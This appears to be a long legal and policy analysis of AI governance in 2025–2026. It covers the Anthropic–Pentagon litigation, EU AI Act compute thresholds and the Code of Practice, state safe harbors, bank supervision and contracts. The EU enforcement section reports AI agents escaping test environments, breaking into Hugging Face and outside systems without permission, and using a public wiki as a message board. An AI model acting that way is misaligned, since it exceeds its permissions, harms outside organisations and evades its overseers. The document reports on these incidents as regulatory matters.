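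| Designation under a 2010 law | Bars Anthropic from work on national security systems | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 law | Bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has sought a rehearing |
| Hegseth's post | Bars military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Trump's post | Ends all federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | Agencies' compliance ruled unlawful on 27 August |

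Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memo, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government said the dispute was about a contract and involved no speech, but Lin, citing *Vullo*, held that pressure on a company's business relationships can still suppress speech.

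Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that the 2010 law was aimed at covert sabotage by "an adversary", not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no constitutional authority for his order to agencies.

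The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic, and argued that his post therefore had no legal effect. Lin applied the test from *Bennett v. Spear* and held that the post was final agency action. Hegseth had announced a settled decision in unqualified terms, and the department could enforce it by quietly denying contracts to companies that disobeyed. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and law firms were suggesting that military contractors reconsider their ties to the company. This reasoning bears on guidance more generally, because under it officials cannot escape review of a command merely because they had no power to give it.

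### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security tasks, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

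The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference between the courts. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The timing does not show which of these was the motive, because Amodei refused the terms and criticised them in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it gives both the terms and the publicity as reasons. It is therefore hard to treat the publicity as irrelevant, though the government may be right that it would have designated a company that refused privately.

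Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading and neglected what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned of greater uncertainty for all contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

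On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The September ruling stands in the meantime, but it did not revive the wider bans that Lin had found unlawful.

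### What a contract may demand

Even an ordinary decision to end a contract can violate the First Amendment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish hauler who had criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that contractors have some protection against such retaliation, and that courts must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a customer. Under *Umbehr*, Anthropic could have sued even if the department had only cancelled its agreement, but it would have had to show that the department did so at least partly because of its criticism, and not just because it refused the terms.

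The Constitution also limits which terms the government can set. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that Congress could decide which activities to pay for, but could not use the money to make the groups profess its views as their own, including in work they funded themselves. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, cited the case in a brief supporting Anthropic, arguing that the government had imposed conditions outside the relevant contract.

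Under that distinction, an agency can probably require a model it buys to give its own staff neutral answers. It probably could not require the developer, as a condition of the purchase, to change its public chatbot or stop publishing essays about AI policy. Executive Order 14319 comes close to that limit because it covers how developers build a model, and they may build one model for everyone. But the order applies only to purchases, lets developers meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, and allows them to make a separate version for the government.

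A developer may still change its public model to avoid maintaining two versions. Suppose a separate government version would cost $5 million a year to maintain, while releasing that version to everyone would lose the developer $1 million in private sales. The developer would probably release it to everyone, and users who disliked the change would struggle to challenge it in court because no official demanded it.

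## Europe from 2025: a code and guidelines backed by a statute

The European Union regulates the models that private customers use as well as those that governments buy. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

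The act does not specify how large a general-purpose model has to be or how much testing is enough. Two documents from July 2025 answer such questions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote guidelines on who has the duties, while independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice on how to fulfil them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission announced in them that it would enforce the act according to its own interpretation. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats both points in plainer words.

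### Two compute thresholds

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, while an unusually versatile model can qualify below the 10²³ threshold.

That number is not in the act. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that several of its small example models came from academics and non-profit groups and were unrepresentative. A company with a model trained on 5 × 10²² operations would probably have been regulated under the draft but probably is not under the final text. The European Parliament did not vote on the change.

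The act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. A provider that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training starts. The provider may seek an exemption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has risks to manage. DeepSeek's V3, which was far below Biden's threshold, is at about a third of this one. Unlike Biden's order, the act lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

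### When a customer becomes a provider

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure compares its modification with a third of the relevant compute threshold instead.

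Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, but the coding company Cursor is an exception. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The base accounted for roughly 25 per cent of Composer 2's compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, on the same base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85 per cent of the compute.

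The Commission suggests estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data, the formula used earlier for DeepSeek's V3. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Kimi K2.5 activates 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion word fragments. The formula is meant for models that use all their parameters at once, so the active number gives a better estimate for Kimi K2.5 than the total. The result is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

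| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the Kimi K2.5 base | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's own training | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

Cursor's training for Composer 2 was about nine times the one-third threshold, so on these figures Cursor is a provider if it offers the model in the EU. If the model did not pose systemic risk, Cursor would only have to document its own changes and training data. But the Commission also counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, and the total for Composer 2 is slightly above 10²⁵. Composer 2 would therefore be presumed to be a model with systemic risk, although its base model was not one.

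These estimates are too rough to establish whether Composer 2 exceeds the threshold. If the base supplied 30 per cent of the compute rather than 25, the total would fall just under the threshold, and the Commission tolerates errors of 30 per cent. Composer 2.5 would stay above the threshold even with a 30 per cent error. If the count of 15.5 trillion leaves out some of Moonshot's training, all the totals are too low.

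By contrast, a law firm that fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on 100 million word fragments from its contracts would use about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The one-third rule spares such firms a great deal of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Someone could use a similarly small amount of training to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and the rule would not make that person a provider. The Commission did leave itself room to judge each case on its facts.

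### The safety chapter

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. It resembles the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul in 2024, except that a regulator oversees compliance. A signatory writes a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory defines levels of risk in advance, decides which are acceptable, and commits to proceed with a model only if its risks stay within the acceptable levels. It normally uses both internal and outside evaluators. By the time the model goes on sale, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should have a report explaining the decision to proceed.

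As with NIST's framework, the developer chooses how much risk to accept, but a European official can read the developer's reasons and ask for better ones.

The chapter also puts numbers on duties that the act leaves vague. The act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

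### Who signed, and what they gained

The European Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Accexible, which had been listed in April, was no longer there.

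Google signed but warned about unintended consequences of the act. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter and called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and Cursor are also missing from the September list.

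Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they prove compliance. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce their fines in recognition of measures they have taken under it. During the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company outside the code has to explain how its own measures satisfy the act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. The Commission warned that such companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. xAI is outside the code on transparency and copyright.

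Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could say no. Still, the accusation has some substance, because even a company that rejects the code may have to measure itself against it. The AI Office's first formal questions led Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, to a similar view of what the office expects. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the choice for providers is to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way".

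The statute behind the code lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three months of outside testing would cost a developer $40 million. If its annual turnover is $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. With the same 5 per cent chance of pursuit, $20 million in costs and 30 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost of skipping the tests is 0.05 × (20 + 0.3 × 1,200), or $19 million, so the developer would still skip them. If losing also meant leaving the European market at a cost of $2 billion, the expected cost would be $49 million and the developer would run the tests. The power to remove a model may therefore matter more to a rich company than the fine.

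### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It started with a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it sets out how companies must give officials access to a model and what rights companies have before being fined.

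On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that were not already talking to it informally, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about safety. An incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The office also opened separate channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models.

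By then developers had lost control of several AI agents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. An Anthropic model had also entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another episode, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when it had received the report, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers it was "high time" to get their house in order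 and raised the possibility of recalls.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code and were in close contact with the Commission, but its first investigation still included them, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, monitoring and whether models run in environments they cannot escape. She was speaking to the act's scientific panel, which the European Commission had convened on 9 October for a special meeting on loss of control.

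The investigation may depend on whether the act applies to models before they go on the market. The act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, and lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers the incidents. In the guidelines, the Commission says a model's life begins with its main training run and expects providers to assess systemic risks from then on. It also counts cyber attacks related to a model among the serious incidents that providers must report. The exemption is hardest to invoke for a model that was already on the market when it escaped a test. For an unreleased model, the companies have a reasonable argument that it applies. The guidelines cannot settle that question, so a court would have to decide whether the Commission's reading fits the act.

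Up to early December, all known measures against providers were requests for information. Before issuing an order, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue in which a company offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding. No American official could make the White House pledges of 2023 binding.

### Traces in company documents

The clearest safety policy change in line with the code came from Google DeepMind. In September 2025, two months after the code appeared, it added harmful manipulation, one of the code's four compulsory risks, to the dangerous capabilities tracked in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google presented the change as a product of its own research, which may be true, but the company had just signed a document that required it to assess that risk. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the code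 was final. After signing the code, it could still leave persuasion out of the framework, but it had to address manipulation in its reports to the AI Office.

Signing the code may also have sped up xAI's work. The company published its finished risk management framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after it agreed to the safety chapter. But the framework was already due under the Seoul commitments, and xAI had missed its own May deadline for finishing it. Later changes are even harder to attribute to the code, because California enacted a law on safety frameworks in September 2025.

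The code may matter most where a company has weakened a public promise. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to hold back models unilaterally, but it remained a signatory. It was therefore still committed to the AI Office to proceed only if it judged the risks acceptable, and to explain that judgment. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this restrains the company, because the full reports are confidential and signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to manage the risks.

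### Soft law in European courts

A provider that thinks the Commission has misread the act can ignore the guidelines and defend itself later. It probably cannot have them annulled directly, because the EU treaties let the Court of Justice annul only acts intended to have legal effects, which excludes recommendations and opinions.

The Court applied that rule strictly in *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P) in 2018. Belgium had challenged a Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, which it saw as a disguised attempt to harmonise national gambling laws. The judges looked at the recommendation's wording, content and context, found that the Commission had not intended it to bind anyone, and refused to hear the case. Michal Bobek, the advocate general advising the Court, had urged it to give more weight to the practical pressure such documents create, much as the American judges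 in *Appalachian Power* had done, but the Court did not follow his advice.

Soft law can still affect the outcome of a case. In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), a worker in Belgium relied on two Commission recommendations to seek compensation for a hand condition missing from the national list of occupational diseases. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges must take recommendations into account, especially when these help to interpret binding law. It added that it could rule on the validity of any act of an EU institution if a national court asked.

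French banks later used that second route. In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and oversee consumer products. France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would comply and expected banks to do the same. The French banking federation, the FBF, challenged the announcement in France's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. In *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19), decided in 2021, the Court confirmed that nobody could seek the direct annulment of the guidelines because they were not binding. It still reviewed, at the French court's request, whether the agency had stayed within its powers, and it upheld the guidelines. The federation did not need the personal stake that a direct challenge requires, although national law could determine whether it was allowed to sue.

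AI developers will have fewer chances to use this route. The French banks had a national decision to challenge, but only the Commission enforces the act against providers of general-purpose models, so there is usually no national regulator to sue. A private dispute might offer another way to reach the Court of Justice. Suppose a German company sued a rival for unfair competition because the rival had fine-tuned a model without publishing a summary of its training data, and the rival replied that it had used only a fifth of the original compute. If the German court allowed such a claim, it could ask the Court of Justice whether the one-third rule is a correct reading of the act.

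More probably, the guidelines will come before the Court when a provider challenges a fine. The Court will then interpret the act without being bound by the Commission's view. But the guidelines may help the provider. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a pipe cartel case, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and cannot depart from them if that would breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. A company that stayed below the one-third threshold would therefore have a good argument against a fine for failing to act as a provider.

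### What the statute made durable

Europe's system looks sturdier than American guidance because a new commissioner cannot revoke the AI Act, but legislators can still delay its rules. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. The Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to it in a little over eight months, and it took effect in the summer of 2026. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

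Eight months is slow compared with Trump's revocation of Biden's order on his first day in office, but much faster than the 767-day average for the three American repeals described earlier. The lawmakers also negotiated the details, making watermarking duties apply from 2 December 2026, two months earlier than originally proposed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The duties on general-purpose models remained, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule.

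Lawmakers postponed the binding high-risk rules partly because those rules depended heavily on guidance that was late. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to meet the rules, and the Omnibus gave the standards bodies time to finish them. The act had also required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, but the Commission missed the deadline and later issued them in draft.

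The Commission reserved the right to amend or withdraw its guidelines on general-purpose models, and the code is a stopgap until European standards replace it. The duties in the act would outlast both. If the Commission withdrew the one-third rule, Cursor would still have to obey the act, but would have a harder time working out which duties applied to it.

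## How state laws, bank examiners and contracts give federal guidance force

Statutes, usually state ones, can also back American guidance. A state law can protect companies that follow the AI RMF, a bank examiner can ask about it, and a customer can write it into a contract.

### Safe harbors in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. They had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and they could show that they had done so with a risk programme consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it complied with "the latest version" of the framework or with a comparable one.

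Neither protection took effect. Legislators postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department joined a constitutional challenge to it, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the risk programmes. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system will influence such a decision, explain a bad outcome within thirty days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine,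 2026).

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) forbids companies from, among other things, developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. Under its safe harbor, in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable if it discovers its violation through internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile.

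This gives NIST less influence than it seems to. A company can follow another recognised framework instead, and one that discovers the violation through red-teaming or a complaint has the same protection without following any framework. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and must first give the company sixty days to fix the problem. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. The three months of outside testing in the earlier example would cost $40 million, or 200 times the largest single penalty. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected that many companies would face review under the act but few would be punished.

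### When NIST revises the framework

Both states' laws refer to the newest version of NIST's text. If Colorado's act had survived, the White House's instruction to cut references to diversity and misinformation from the AI RMF could have changed the terms of a defence under the act without a vote in Colorado. Texas's law refers to the generative AI profile, which has not changed since 2024, so a new AI RMF would not by itself alter the Texas provision.

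Suppose two other states protect developers that follow the AI RMF. One state's law cites the framework "as amended" and the other's cites the text of 26 January 2023. On 1 March 2027 NIST publishes a version that drops tests for harmful bias and adds tests of whether an AI agent can escape its controls. A developer already spends $1 million a year on bias tests. The escape tests would cost $3 million a year and take four months to set up.

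| | State that cites the framework "as amended" | State that cites the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Protection on 1 March | Lapses until the developer catches up | Continues |
| Bias tests | No longer needed | Still needed |
| Escape tests | Needed, and ready in July | Not needed |
| Yearly cost of staying protected | $3 million | $1 million |

A developer that wants protection in both states pays $4 million a year and is still exposed in the first state from March to July. If the attorney general sues in September over something that happened in February, the developer may also have to argue about whether the February or the September text applies, because "as amended" does not make that clear. The February text is the fairer choice, because nobody could have followed the September text in February.

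The fixed date avoids these problems, but the law becomes outdated. In the second state, a developer could ignore escaping agents altogether and keep its protection until the legislature amended the law. Ohio reached a sensible compromise in a 2018 statute. Companies that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, have a defence in lawsuits over data breaches, and when the publisher revises the framework, companies have a year to adapt.

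Citing future versions also raises a constitutional problem, because it lets a federal agency rewrite part of a state's law, and the state's voters can't remove that agency's officials. In *Freimuth v. State* (1972), a drugs case, Florida's Supreme Court held that the legislature could adopt existing federal rules but could not adopt future ones in advance. Courts in other states have been more lenient, and legislators still cite future versions. Colorado's replacement act, for instance, cites a federal rule on identity theft "as amended".

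The objection is weaker for a safe harbor than for a duty, since nobody has to use the safe harbor and both the Colorado and Texas versions accepted other frameworks. But a court that took the objection seriously might uphold the statute by reading it to mean the version of the framework that existed when the legislature passed it, in which case a developer that had adopted each later revision would have followed the wrong version.

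### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53 affects frontier developers more directly. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the main threshold in Biden's revoked order. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

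Under SB 53, a developer whose framework commits it to testing for misuse in the way NIST recommends must do so. The law does not require developers to adopt NIST's advice, and a developer can drop the commitment later by publishing the change and a justification within thirty days. Developers therefore choose which guidance binds them and for how long, but a commitment is enforceable while it lasts, unlike the White House pledges of 2023.

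A less noticed provision of SB 53 could make future federal guidance on AI incidents enforceable under California law, even while it remains voluntary under federal law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days. The office may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may choose to follow that document instead. A developer that makes this choice violates SB 53 if it fails to meet the document's standards.

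New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to resemble SB 53. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use recognised standards and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

### What bank examiners ask

Banks have faced this kind of pressure for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty statistical model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. Banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

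The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The extra word makes little difference, because a footnote in the shared text allows action against any illegal or unsafe practice that results from poor management of model risk. A bank may ignore the guidance, but its examiners can still act if one of its models puts the bank in danger.

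The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the models that frontier developers mainly sell. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on how banks use such AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

In August the OCC and the FDIC went further and adopted a legislative rule limiting when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", the finding they use when they want a bank to correct a weakness. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision Unsafe and Unsound Final Rule* says such informal findings "often operate as de facto mandates". Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may now issue one only for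 an actual violation of law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. For anything less, they can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to disregard.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay suppliers and keeps no record of what the agent is permitted to do. An examiner can probably only make an observation if the agent can pay out no more than $500 a day, but the same missing record could justify a formal finding if the agent can move $500 million.

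The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Fed's limits on examiners will therefore be easier to reverse than those of the OCC and FDIC. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the new limits because of the risks from AI.

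Two days after the rule took effect, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help examiners assess banks' generative and agentic AI. Its sixteen components include testing, cybersecurity and supplier management. It ranks systems by the harm they could do, so a simple agent that can start a payment may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework sets no expectations for banks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it shows them what examiners may consider.

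Many banks will probably prepare answers to those questions, and for some they will need documents from the AI developer. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators had been asking about AI in routine examinations since at least June. State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The August rule reduced what an examiner can do about a poor answer, so these questions may carry less weight than they would have in 2025.

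### The Treasury's 230 control objectives

On 19 February 2026 the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts the AI RMF to finance and adds 230 control objectives. More than a hundred financial institutions helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Many of the controls specify who is responsible for a task and what evidence should hold up in an audit, so it is much easier to check whether a bank has followed them than whether it has followed the AI RMF.

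The framework creates no legal duties, but the law firm ZwillGen expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations, even if no regulator formally adopts it (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). This is a forecast, but it fits what Parrillo found about compliance staff.

The framework's citations can also go out of date quickly. KPMG's *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute* shows that its references include SR 11-7. The agencies rescinded SR 11-7 fifty-seven days after the Treasury released the framework.

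### Contracts, insurance and negligence

A private contract can make guidance binding without any regulator. If a hospital's contract requires an AI supplier to "maintain a risk programme consistent with the NIST AI RMF", the hospital can sue or cancel if the supplier fails to do so. The parties also have to decide whether the clause covers only the current framework or future versions too. A careful supplier would resist promising to follow versions that NIST has not yet published.

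States can limit what these contracts achieve. Colorado's replacement act voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so a lender can't pass that liability to its AI supplier. The act also exempts a general chatbot if the developer's acceptable use policy forbids using its output in consequential decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them.

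Insurers can apply similar pressure when they decide whom to cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. The growth rate is so high partly because there were very few such lawsuits in 2021. Cyber insurance shows how the pressure could work. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, throughout its systems. A false answer could put the company's cover at risk even if no statute required the login check. An insurer could ask about the AI RMF in the same way.

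Guidance can also affect the liability of a company that never promised to follow it. In a negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and courts often admit voluntary standards as evidence of what careful companies do, though that evidence is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the Second Circuit still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

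Suppose criminals use a new model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. If the developer never tested whether the model could help with hacking, the hospital's lawyers can show the jury that NIST's profile suggested planning such tests before building a highly capable model. If the developer did test it, it can cite the profile in its defence. But under the AI RMF, developers decide how much risk to accept, so following the framework would not prove that the accepted risk was reasonable. The hospital would also have to prove that tests would have prevented the attack. Guidance used this way raises q, the chance of losing in the earlier formula, for a developer that ignored it, even if the agency that wrote it has no interest in the case.

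### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with one light national policy. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. It told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. It also gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name.

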